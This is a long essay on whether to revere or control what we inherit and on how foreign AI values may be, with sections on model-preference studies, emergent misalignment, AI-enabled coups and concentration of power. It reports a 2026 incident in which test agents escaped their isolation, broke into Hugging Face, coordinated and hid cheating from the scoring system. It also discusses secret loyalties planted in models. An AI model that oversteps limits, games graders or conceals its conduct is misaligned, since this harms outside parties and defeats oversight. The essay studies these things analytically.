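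Smallpox is a harder case for anyone who reveres what is given. It was natural and very old, and it killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Health workers eradicated it by tracking down the remaining cases and vaccinating the people around them, and the World Health Organization declared it gone in 1980. Hardly anyone thinks we should have accepted it as a gift. Sandel can agree, because he distinguishes medicine, which he sees as helping people's natural capacities flourish, from attempts to improve on those capacities.

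But the line is hard to draw. Vaccines give people an immunity they weren't born with. *Designing Life*, a review of Sandel's book in *America*, describes a puzzle about growth hormones. If a doctor may give them to a child who would otherwise be under five feet tall, why not to one who would be six feet tall and wants to play basketball? There may be good answers, but they will be about health, fairness or the child's interests, because the child's natural height doesn't settle the question.

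Carlsmith finds the same problem in any attempt to take moral guidance from nature. Some ants raid other colonies and raise the captured young as labourers. And if humans are part of nature, then so is the person with the chainsaw, and we can't learn from nature whether he should stop.

Reverence can also be an excuse for doing nothing. Yudkowsky's story *The Sword of the Good* has wizards who, like Le Guin's, warn against upsetting the world's balance. The villain replies that wizards talk about balance only when they don't want to help the poor and the sick. This persuades the hero, who kills a wizard at the villain's request. After a magic sword shows that the villain's intentions are good, the hero helps him gain unlimited power. Carlsmith thinks the accusation has some merit, but the ending alarms him because the hero never asks whether the killing was necessary and nobody will be able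 to hold the new ruler to account.

### Do we just prefer what we are used to?

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this kind of bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to increase human intelligence. We can ask whether reducing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is about right. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they prefer it because it is familiar.

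Bostrom and Ord add a second version for people who worry about the risks of change. A poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and doctors use a safe and permanent therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later, the poison starts to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they ever were. If it would be wrong to raise intelligence above its old level, perhaps they should put more poison in the water, but few people would want to.

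The same questions apply to control. Someone who thinks that choosing their children's genes would give parents too much control can ask whether parents already have too much, since they choose schools and vaccines. Rosa has an answer in principle, because he thinks that total control and total helplessness are both bad. He would still have to show that people now have too much control rather than too little, and that probably differs between a software engineer and a subsistence farmer. Sandel can reply that the test compares overall consequences, while he objects to an attitude. But he then needs another reason to think that his objection is more than a fondness for how families have always worked.

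A preference for what already exists isn't always a bias, though. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher G.A. Cohen, who thought there was some reason not to replace his Oxford college, All Souls, with something better, simply because it was valuable and already there. Parents feel this much more strongly about their children, and wouldn't swap a daughter for a slightly cleverer one. Carlsmith gives the principle limited weight, because he thinks people should often replace something when they can get something better, after accounting for the risks, the disruption and their attachment to what they have. Cohen's principle also covers only valuable things, so it gives no reason to preserve smallpox.

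### Is it just a feeling?

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, reviewed Carlsmith's *On green* and suggested that it mostly describes companionate love, the warm attachment associated with the hormone oxytocin. Most people feel it for their families, and some extend it to trees or the universe. Wentworth believes he is probably genetically unable to feel it. He thinks people evolved to love babies this way because babies are so much trouble, and he sees no reason to use the same feeling to judge how far to trust the world. He doesn't object to people valuing it for its own sake, but he doesn't value it that way himself.

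Other readers disagreed with him about whether the attitude was useful. One argued that people who respect what they don't understand are less likely to cause a disaster on their own initiative and are easier to trust. Another remembered being an anxious child who could float only after he stopped struggling, and gave China's campaign to exterminate sparrows as an example of what happens without such respect. A sceptic answered that such failures often show only a lack of skill, because people try a hopeless method and then declare the goal beyond human power.

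These are mostly arguments about prudence, so they don't settle whether there is anything more to the attitude. Wentworth's explanation doesn't settle it either. One reader felt so much companionate love as a child that he kept his outgrown shoes and threw frozen peas outside to give them a chance to grow, yet he still disliked the attitude in the essay. And if a hormone does explain the feeling, it may also explain why parents love their children, and few parents would see that as a reason to stop loving them.

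Another reviewer complained that Carlsmith never shows whether the attitude is good or merely feels good sometimes, and that after a very long series he ends up close to Yudkowsky. The first complaint is fair about what he says of the redwood, but less fair about attunement, where he gives a reason why people who think only about facts and desires will miss something.

### Love without trust

In the last essay of the series, Carlsmith ends up accepting much of deep atheism, but he thinks that how far we trust something is a separate question from how we feel about it. Someone can take bear spray into the woods without thinking that a bear's eyes are dead. A mother can adore her five-year-old son without letting him manage her money. The horror writer H.P. Lovecraft and the astronomer Carl Sagan both described a vast, indifferent universe, Lovecraft with horror and Sagan with wonder.

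Carlsmith borrows a distinction from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, between love that depends on the child meeting a standard and love that stays when the child falls short. Parents who love in either way can see the same faults and make the same predictions. He also quotes G.K. Chesterton, who thought we should be loyal to the world as we would be to a family fortress, which we have more reason to defend the more miserable it is. This kind of love makes people want to change things. Carlsmith accepts that it has limits, and says that if hell existed we should destroy it.

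He therefore praises strength, growth and technology, and he thinks people who share Le Guin's outlook are too reluctant to use the word "enemy". In his view, people should fight some things, such as cancer and invading Nazi soldiers, even without fully understanding them. Once, while he was writing in favour of letting go, something reminded him how much suffering there is, and he no longer liked what he had written.

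Reverence can change how people use force and what they do afterwards, and it would matter little if it didn't. A ranger who respects bears will drive one away with spray if he can, and shoot it only if he must. Carlsmith describes a scene in Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America* in which a nurse asks for a prayer over the body of Roy Cohn, a cruel man who died without repenting. He points out that this sort of forgiveness is easier once your enemy can no longer hurt you. To that extent, being protected from people makes it possible to treat them gently.

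### Scope and manner

A bad attitude doesn't make an act wrong. A vain doctor who enjoys her power over disease is still right to vaccinate, and Timothy Treadwell's devotion to the bears didn't make his camp safe. So even if the wish for mastery is a fault, it doesn't follow that people should give up control. They may have to want less control, or exercise it differently.

This is hardly an objection to protecting people. They can enjoy their neighbours' unpredictable company only if those neighbours don't kill them. The people who eradicated smallpox could want to be rid of one virus without wanting power over every living thing. Protection becomes a kind of mastery only when people treat everything unpredictable as a threat, like a parent who never lets a child climb a tree.

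The objection matters more for steering, especially if someone wants the future to contain only what they have chosen. Wanting it to contain love and joy is different. Carlsmith likes the comparison with a garden, where people plant and weed but also let things grow and enjoy what comes up. In this spirit, a generation could try to prevent a future of paperclips and leave nearly everything else to its descendants.

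Whether that would be enough depends on how fragile value is. If most futures that people would recognise as decent are also good, a gardener loses little by being relaxed and gets to enjoy being surprised. If Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, the same attitude could lead to the loss of almost all the future's value, and few people would accept that to avoid being overbearing.

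## How foreign AI values are compared with those of our descendants

How relaxed a generation can be about its successors also depends on how different they will be. Hanson expects AIs to resemble us, because companies will train them for human jobs, and he expects our human descendants to become very strange even if nobody builds AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect present training methods to leave AIs with preferences that nobody chose, and Grace suspects that biology keeps human values from changing much. Carlsmith thinks Hanson may overestimate how horrified the ancient Greeks, or even hunter-gatherers, would be by our values if they thought carefully about them. He might also disagree with Hanson about how much people would change in a future without AI, though he says it isn't very clear what would count as such a future.

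Nobody can check these predictions directly, because neither the powerful AIs nor the distant descendants exist yet. Researchers can study today's models and measure how much human values have changed in recent decades. An AI's current behavior is some evidence of whether people will need protection from it, but it is much harder to observe whether its values would produce a good future.

### Do today's models have settled preferences?

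Language models learn to predict text, mostly written by people, and developers then train them further to be helpful assistants. A model could therefore answer questions about its values as an actor would, without having settled preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers were consistent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring them to answer A or B.

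Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no consistent ranking of drinks. A model that answered at random would produce a loop like this in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also gave each event an average score, with a variance to allow for inconsistent choices, and predicted each choice from the difference between two scores. If two events have average scores of 2 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the higher one about 84 per cent of the time. These scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire.

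Larger models agreed with each other more, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text. More capable models gave lower scores to gaining power by force, but also to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that models resist attempts to change them. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

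Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison between countries in *Randomness, Not Representation*. GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally when it had to favour one side, but when it could answer "no preference", it did so for every pair. They also found that five leading models changed their answers to opinion surveys when only the order of the options changed, or when the models had to answer with a number instead of words. These changes were often larger than the typical difference between people in different countries.

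Neither of GPT-4o's answers obviously reflects its real preferences. A tactful person who slightly preferred one nationality would also choose "no preference" if given the option. But a ranking that disappears when the model can decline to rank is weak evidence that the model would sacrifice ten people for one. Question wording affects people's answers too, and Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such tests are worthless.

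### Making models do what they choose

A model's choices are better evidence of what it prefers when it has to carry them out. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten companies and made them start on whichever one they picked. The models were more likely to choose the short version of a dull task, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also tended to avoid questions when the person asking wouldn't welcome an honest answer.

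The researchers then let the models write freely and wrote questions that would prompt that kind of writing. Nearly all the models preferred these to every type of question from real people. The gap between the most and least popular types was usually large enough for a model to choose the favourite 97 per cent of the time. When the tasks came from real occupations, models liked scientific and technical work and disliked real estate, though they agreed with each other less about these tasks than about questions.

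Hanson could reasonably find this encouraging, since plenty of office workers would also rather skip the filing, avoid an awkward conversation and get on with their own writing. But developers often reward models for doing tedious work, and nothing obvious in their training explains the models' dislike of real estate. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues think many of these preferences don't come from what developers were trying to teach. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that, although accidental preferences aren't necessarily harmful.

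These preferences are about tasks, and they may not be strong. The researchers mention another team that tried to improve models' work by appealing to their preferences and found no reliable effect. A separate study of models' actual choices found only moderate consistency. Even if the preferences are real, they are very weak evidence of what a model would do if it controlled a galaxy.

### How closely do models match people?

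In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked models and people the same questions. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, about subjects such as jobs, money and marriage, and had two language models write possible responses. Each response expressed one of ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, security, tradition and power. Ten leading models, five American and five Chinese, and 47 people who were born and lived in the United States chose between the responses and completed a standard questionnaire about their values.

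The average model and the average person ranked the ten values very similarly. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the dilemmas. The participants' questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.79 with those from an earlier study of people, so on this measure the models were closer to the participants than the people in that study were.

The study's design may make the match look closer than it is, so the result may support Hanson less than it seems to. Language models wrote the responses. If the responses expressing power sounded unpleasant and those expressing benevolence sounded sensible, people and models might choose alike even if they cared about very different things. The correlation also measures only whether scores rise and fall together, so it doesn't reflect the models' higher scores overall. And the dilemmas were mostly everyday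 ones, on which even rival moral theories tend to agree.

Khan and colleagues used a different method and got a much less flattering result. They asked models to answer survey questions as people from particular countries would, then measured how far the answers were from real people's. With the best prompt they tried, the models were on average about twice as far from people as people from different countries were from each other. With a simpler prompt, they were six times as far. This measures how well models can imitate a nationality rather than what they prefer themselves, but it shows how much the apparent distance between models and people depends on the test.

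The models in Huang and colleagues' study also gave very similar answers to the dilemmas. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from -0.79 to 0.98. Some of the variety among people is probably noise, since each person answered only about 107 dilemmas and the models answered thousands. But if models really are so alike, they will tend to share any mistake in their values. Hanson relies on competition between AIs to keep them civil, and that works less well if none of them detects the mistake.

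Neither people nor models consistently acted on their stated values. The correlation between their questionnaire answers and their choices was about 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models. So a model can resemble us in failing to act on its stated values, and that resemblance isn't reassuring if those values were the reason for trusting it.

### How easily a model's character changes

Testing a model's values also reveals little about how stable they are. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, its answers on subjects unrelated to code sometimes included malicious advice and the claim that humans should be slaves.

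In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had slightly worse effects than obviously wrong advice. They also caused the problem by rewarding a model with a score for wrong answers, without showing it any examples.

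To find out why, they used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into often interpretable parts. One part, which they called a "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misbehaving models behave better. This suggests that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of people, and that the extra training pushed it towards the unpleasant ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that this account is incomplete, because the model's grasp of different characters may also break down.

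Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four models that anyone can download. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 per cent of a set of open-ended questions. After similar training on good advice, they almost never did. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the parts of the models responsible, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents didn't reliably make the models misbehave, but training on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. So bad stories on the web can't be the whole cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity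 before the extra training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.

This evidence partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that developers trained a model to do one thing and got a different character, whereas most people who learn to do shoddy work don't start recommending slavery. Hanson can reply that the bad character is a familiar human one, unlike the paperclipper's, and that the change is easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the bad character with about 200 good examples.

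However, an AI that resembles a human isn't necessarily safe, since some humans are tyrants. A model that can imitate almost anyone has learned from the worst people as well as the best. Its safety therefore depends on which character it adopts and how firmly it keeps to it, and these experiments suggest that its hold on that character can be weak.

### When agents went outside their limits

What AIs do when they can affect the world matters more than the preferences they show in tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with reduced safeguards. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the isolation OpenAI had set up. They broke into parts of the company's own infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road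 ahead* (2026) that these actions were misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had assigned.

At first, the agents seemed simply to have been too determined to finish the job. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said they were trying to solve the evaluation, and that a Hugging Face employee thought the agent he had studied wasn't trying to break things. In August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a fuller investigation. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

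In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood reports that the attack began when one agent decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. Others soon joined it in working out how to cheat. The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that the agents could trick it. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, mostly from the scoring system. Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

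These events are strong evidence about obedience. The agents ignored limits that OpenAI had deliberately set, and an outside company suffered as a result. A student who breaks into the examiner's office may care only about his marks, but his teachers would still learn that he puts his marks above other people's property. Similarly, the agents gave other people's boundaries too little weight, at least while trying to pass a test.

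But their conduct is much weaker evidence about what they would want for the future. Wanting a high score in one test doesn't reveal whether an agent would prefer a world of happy people or a world of paperclips, or whether it has any preference. The circumstances were also unusual, since OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and assigned the agents to attack computer systems. An agent in an office might behave better, or it might behave just as badly to meet a sales target. In the training experiments at OpenAI, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become generally malicious, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. So an AI might be dangerous to its overseers without being generally malicious.

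The events also bear on the objection that AIs wouldn't naturally unite against people. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were posting. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, which is more than most human strangers would do for each other. This makes it harder to assume that agents would be too suspicious or selfish to conspire.

However, copies of a single unreleased model did most of this, all the agents were taking the same kind of test, and helping one another rarely meant losing anything they wanted. They cooperated to cheat and showed no sign of planning to overpower people. Hundreds of agents that used the message board took no part in the attack, and one refused because it considered the activity malicious. A conspiracy to harm people might meet more refusals, and it would have to include AIs from rival companies to be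 the united front that Hanson doubts. Still, the case shows that similar agents can quickly form a coalition around a shared interest, which is worrying because a company may run thousands of copies of one model.

The investigation was brief and narrow. OpenAI provided the data, nearly all of it from a single week, and the investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. According to the security news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

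The Decoder reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which agents left their permitted environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. We can't tell from these reports how often agents behave well, because nobody writes a report when nothing happens. We also know much more about what the agents did than why they did it. METR wants the companies to keep systematic records and let independent researchers investigate what "motives" led to the misbehaviour and how training produced them.

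### How far human values have moved

Hanson also claims that human values would change just as much without AI. Surveys support part of this claim. In 1958, 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and by 2021 the figure was 94 per cent. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022. Many people saw majority opinion reverse within their lifetimes.

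Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker (2000) used it to study 65 societies in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*. As countries grew richer, people tended to become more tolerant and less attached to traditional authority. But differences persisted, for example between historically Protestant and historically Confucian societies. The trend could also reverse. After communism fell and the Russian economy collapsed, Russians became more concerned with survival and less with expressing themselves.

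Countries' values do not seem to be converging either. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that the values of 76 countries grew further apart between 1981 and 2022. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, as rich Western countries moved away from many others. This supports Hanson's view that values follow circumstances more than it supports the view that everyone gradually discovers the same moral truths.

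Other values have barely changed. Large majorities in nearly every country still say that family is very important to them. Schwartz and Anat Bardi found in 2001 that people in very different countries ranked basic values in a broadly similar order, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. The American participants and the models in Huang and colleagues' study also ranked power low. People may disagree fiercely about whom someone should marry but agree that loving and caring for someone matters.

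Four decades of surveys are too short a record to predict which kind of change will dominate over a thousand years. If values keep moving in one direction, a fiftyfold speed-up like the one Hanson predicts will take them fifty times as far in the same period. If each change is as likely to undo the last one as to extend it, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of changes, so the same speed-up would take values about seven times as far. If biology pulls people back whenever they go too far, the distance eventually stops growing, however fast the changes come. The rise in support for interracial marriage looks like the first case, the Russian reversal partly resembles the second, and the constant importance of family suggests the third. So the surveys confirm that human values can change quickly, but they don't show that our descendants' values would end up as far from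 ours as a paperclipper's.

### Drift or learning?

Much of the measured change may not be drift, meaning change that happens for reasons other than careful thought. Some people who opposed interracial marriage believed false things about race, and dropped their opposition when they learned better. As with the Greeks, we can't tell whether the change was drift by whether we approve of the result.

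It is more informative to ask whether people changed their own minds or were replaced by people with different opinions. Many older Americans who once opposed same-sex marriage came to support it, often after finding out that a friend or relative was gay. That looks at least partly like learning, because they discovered something about people they already loved. By contrast, a 2005 study by David Voas and Alasdair Crockett found that religion in Britain was declining mainly because each generation was less religious than the one before, while individual adults changed much less. The decline came mostly from believers' children never acquiring the faith, rather than from people reasoning their way out of it.

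Even this test is imperfect, because an adult can change her mind to fit in at work, and a young person can reject a religion for good reasons. Surveys record what people think but rarely why, and none measures what people would think after much longer reflection. Hanson may well be right that much of the change was drift, but nobody has measured how much.

It would also be useful to ask today's models the questions from the 1981 survey and check whether their answers are closer than the 1981 answers to those people give now. If so, models share our opinions more than our parents did. This wouldn't be surprising, since models learn from recent text that expresses those opinions, and it would tell us little about how their values would change next.

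### What would change people's minds?

Some possible findings ought to worry Hanson. Models might keep agreeing with people about everyday dilemmas but make choices in unfamiliar ones that nearly everyone finds senseless. Their unexplained preferences might also grow stronger as they become more capable. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues have already found this pattern for preferences in general. Hanson would have even more reason to worry if agents from rival companies cooperated against people who hadn't given them a test to pass or a score to maximize.

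His critics should become more optimistic if a model still behaved decently after further training on bad examples, and if it behaved well in unfamiliar situations where it had no reason to think anyone was watching. Better evidence that human values drift would also narrow the difference between AIs and our descendants, but only by making humans look worse, which is no reason to think AIs are safe.

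None of the experiments shows what an AI would value on reflection, because nobody has watched a model learn much more, reconsider its values over many years and settle on something. If a little extra training can bring out a different character in a model, it is also unclear which character would do the reflecting. Human behaviour is weak evidence of what people would value on reflection too, but people have at least spent thousands of years arguing about what is worth wanting, and have left a record of those arguments.

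Current behaviour is much better evidence about protection. A landlord who wants to know whether a tenant will break into the flat next door learns more by asking about past burglaries than about the tenant's philosophy. The 2026 incidents are therefore evidence against expecting companies' current training and testing to make agents respect other people's boundaries. If investigators found out how training led to the break-ins, they could help developers prevent more of them, even if nobody could say what the agents would ultimately value.

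## Whether avoiding catastrophe requires concentrated power

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one company, but several others are building similar systems. If developers can't yet train agents to respect other people's boundaries, protecting people means stopping every developer that is too careless, including those unwilling to stop. Some writers conclude that only an authority with enormous power could do this. People who fear AI because it might rule them without their consent have reason to ask whether that authority would do the same.

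### Why some dangers seem to need a ruler

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many white balls, which do good, and some grey ones, but never a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this largely to luck, because nuclear weapons happen to need materials that are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If one adult in a million wanted to blow up a city, several thousand people would now be both willing and able to do it.

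Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is the condition of a world like ours, where states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things nearly everyone opposes, and nothing reliably stops states from harming each other. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

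Bostrom considers four remedies: holding back dangerous inventions, changing people's motives, policing people closely enough to stop them before they act, and governing the world well enough to restrain states. He expects little from the first two. If one inventor gives up an idea, another will probably have it, and if 6,000 people want to bomb a city, changing the minds of half of them still leaves 3,000. To show what enough policing might look like, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that constantly films and records them, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he recognises that a tyrant could use it.

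Policing and world government solve different problems. Cameras in every home might stop people from making bombs in their kitchens, but they wouldn't stop a war between two states that each expect to win by striking first. An enforceable treaty might prevent that war without home surveillance. So the kind of power needed to prevent a catastrophe depends on who could cause it. Training a leading AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so for now inspectors would have to watch a fairly small number of organisations rather than everyone on earth. Yudkowsky jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months, and better training methods could let smaller groups build dangerous AI, in which case inspectors would have to watch many more people.

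Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns that relying too much on governance can do harm. His doubt has some force, since the hypothesis concerns what some future invention might do, not whether that invention is near. A government that built the panopticon in advance would impose all the harms of surveillance to protect people from something that may never exist. It could also mistake a harmless invention for a black ball, and nobody would be free to prove it wrong.

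### Stopping everyone else at once

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He argues that a careful leading developer isn't enough, because less careful ones will soon be able to build the same thing. He concludes that someone has to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a large task that prevents anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. His example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. He gives this example to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a proposal.

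Destroying chips would protect humanity rather than steer its future. But anyone who controlled an AI that could destroy chips in every country at once could also do almost anything else, and nobody could hold them to a promise to stop there. The AI would also have to be strong enough to defeat governments and safe enough to trust with the job, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build one.

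The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that a company planning to disable its rivals' computers does harm long before it acts, because the plan gives those rivals, and every government, a reason to spy on it, race it or attack it first. Critch would rather companies used what they learn to persuade governments to regulate everyone openly. Yudkowsky and Soares now put their hopes in a treaty instead of a single company, though they accept that governments might have to bomb an illegal data centre to enforce it.

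### When the machines obey

An authority strong enough to prevent catastrophe is also strong enough to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study how this could happen. They start from the fact that people who want to seize power have always needed help. In August 1991, for example, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, whereas AI soldiers might have obeyed.

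Davidson and his colleagues worry most about three things. First, a head of state or chief executive could replace officials, soldiers and engineers with AIs that are loyal to him personally, leaving fewer people who could refuse an order or warn the public. Second, someone who helps train an AI could give it a secret loyalty. If that AI then helped train its successors, the loyalty could spread to systems that armies and governments relied on, and nobody would notice until the AIs acted on it. Third, a few people inside a leading project could have exclusive access to systems that were better than any human at hacking, planning or designing weapons. They would have the equivalent of thousands of expert conspirators who would not leak the plan.

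Power can also become concentrated without a coup. In a 2025 article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how economic changes could make a few companies or people extraordinarily rich, and how AI could make it harder for everyone else to understand what was happening and organise against it. This resembles the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and his colleagues fear, except that some humans would still have plenty of it.

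"Humans stay in control" can describe very different futures. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants hasn't escaped human control, but it may leave everyone else more at the owner's mercy than before. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that development must follow a "narrow middle path" between losing control to AI and letting too much power accumulate in one company, person or country. OpenAI is one of the most likely places for power to accumulate, so he can't be the one to judge whether it has stayed on that path.

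Some people want to merge the competing projects for safety or speed. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that such a merger was a bad idea. They thought it would reduce racing between Western companies but could make the race with China worse, and that it would concentrate power.

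### Ten developers or one

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance every year of causing a catastrophe that destroys everything of value. The chance that they all avoid catastrophe for ten years is 0.99 to the power of 100 (ten developers times ten years), or about 37 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. With only one developer, it would be about 10 per cent.

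If survival is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, the future is worth 0.37 on average with ten developers and 0.90 with one, before subtracting the expected loss from the monopolist, or whoever controls it, becoming a tyrant. If *t* is that loss as a share of the surviving future's value, the two arrangements are equally good when 0.90 × (1 − *t*) = 0.37, or when *t* is about 60 per cent. A one-in-three chance of a tyranny that destroyed 90 per cent of the future's value would be an expected loss of 30 per cent, so on these figures a single developer would still be much better.

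| Yearly risk per developer | Catastrophe within ten years, ten developers | Catastrophe within ten years, one developer | Expected loss from tyranny that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 10% | 60% |
| 0.3% | 26% | 3% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 9% |

With a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, the same chance of tyranny would be slightly too high to accept, and at 0.1 per cent it would be far too high. Two people who are equally afraid of tyranny and equally afraid of extinction can therefore disagree about monopoly just because one thinks each developer is ten times as dangerous, and nobody knows how to measure that risk to within a factor of ten.

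The table also suggests a way to avoid the choice. Ten developers with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent each are as likely to get through the decade without a catastrophe as one developer with a yearly risk of 1 per cent. Making all ten developers ten times safer would therefore protect people as much as abolishing nine of them, without creating a monopoly.

The example treats the developers' risks as independent, and dropping that assumption could reverse its result. The developers use similar methods and hire the same people, so they may share the same mistakes. If either all of them would cause a catastrophe or none would, ten developers are no more dangerous than one, and there is no reason to accept any risk of tyranny to get rid of the other nine.

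Accounting for racing changes the threshold only slightly. If a monopolist could cut its yearly risk to 0.1 per cent while ten racing developers stayed at 1 per cent, the threshold would rise from 60 to 63 per cent, because the monopolist was already likely to survive. A monopolist might also become more careless, since customers and critics would have no other developer to compare it with.

The sums are biased against monopoly in one respect, because they include a risk of tyranny only when there is a single developer. Any of the ten might also attempt a coup, although the other nine could resist. The sums also leave out arrangements in which there is only one project but several governments or institutions must agree before it can take a dangerous step. Such an arrangement could provide most of the safety of a single developer with less risk of tyranny. Finally, the sums start with the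 monopoly already in place, but creating it would mean shutting down nine organisations that would rather continue, some of them protected by a rival state.

### Making defence easier

In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposes a way to reduce the danger without concentrating power. He calls it "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised and differential acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people recognise false claims. He points out that mountains protected Switzerland's small self-governing communities, while armies could easily sweep across open plains. If technology gave defenders a similar advantage, people would have less need of a powerful protector.

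Defensive technology protects people while leaving power where it is or spreading it further, and much of it would be useful even if AI turned out to be safe. It works best against dangers that defenders can prepare for. Better air filters would make an engineered plague less deadly, whoever released it, but they wouldn't stop a superintelligence that could attack another way. A technology that protects citizens from a tyrant may also protect criminals from the police. Defences also have to be ready in time, and companies currently have much stronger commercial reasons to improve AI than ventilation.

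In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested that, as well as defence, the world might need to be able to cut its computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. One way would be to build a lock into large-scale AI chips so that they run only if three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The same signature would cover every chip, so any of the three bodies could stop everybody but couldn't stop only its enemies.

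The design shows that a group can have the power to halt things without the power to choose who wins. But one body could threaten to withhold its signature until it got what it wanted. Chips already sold also don't have the lock, and a government with its own chip factories could leave it out.

### Treaties and inspectors

Rival states can also restrain each other directly. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Neither ruled the other, and they continued to disagree about almost everything else. Such a treaty is a form of protection because it bans certain weapons without deciding the rest of the future, so the biologist who wants to cure malaria and the missionary who wants to convert the world can both live under it.

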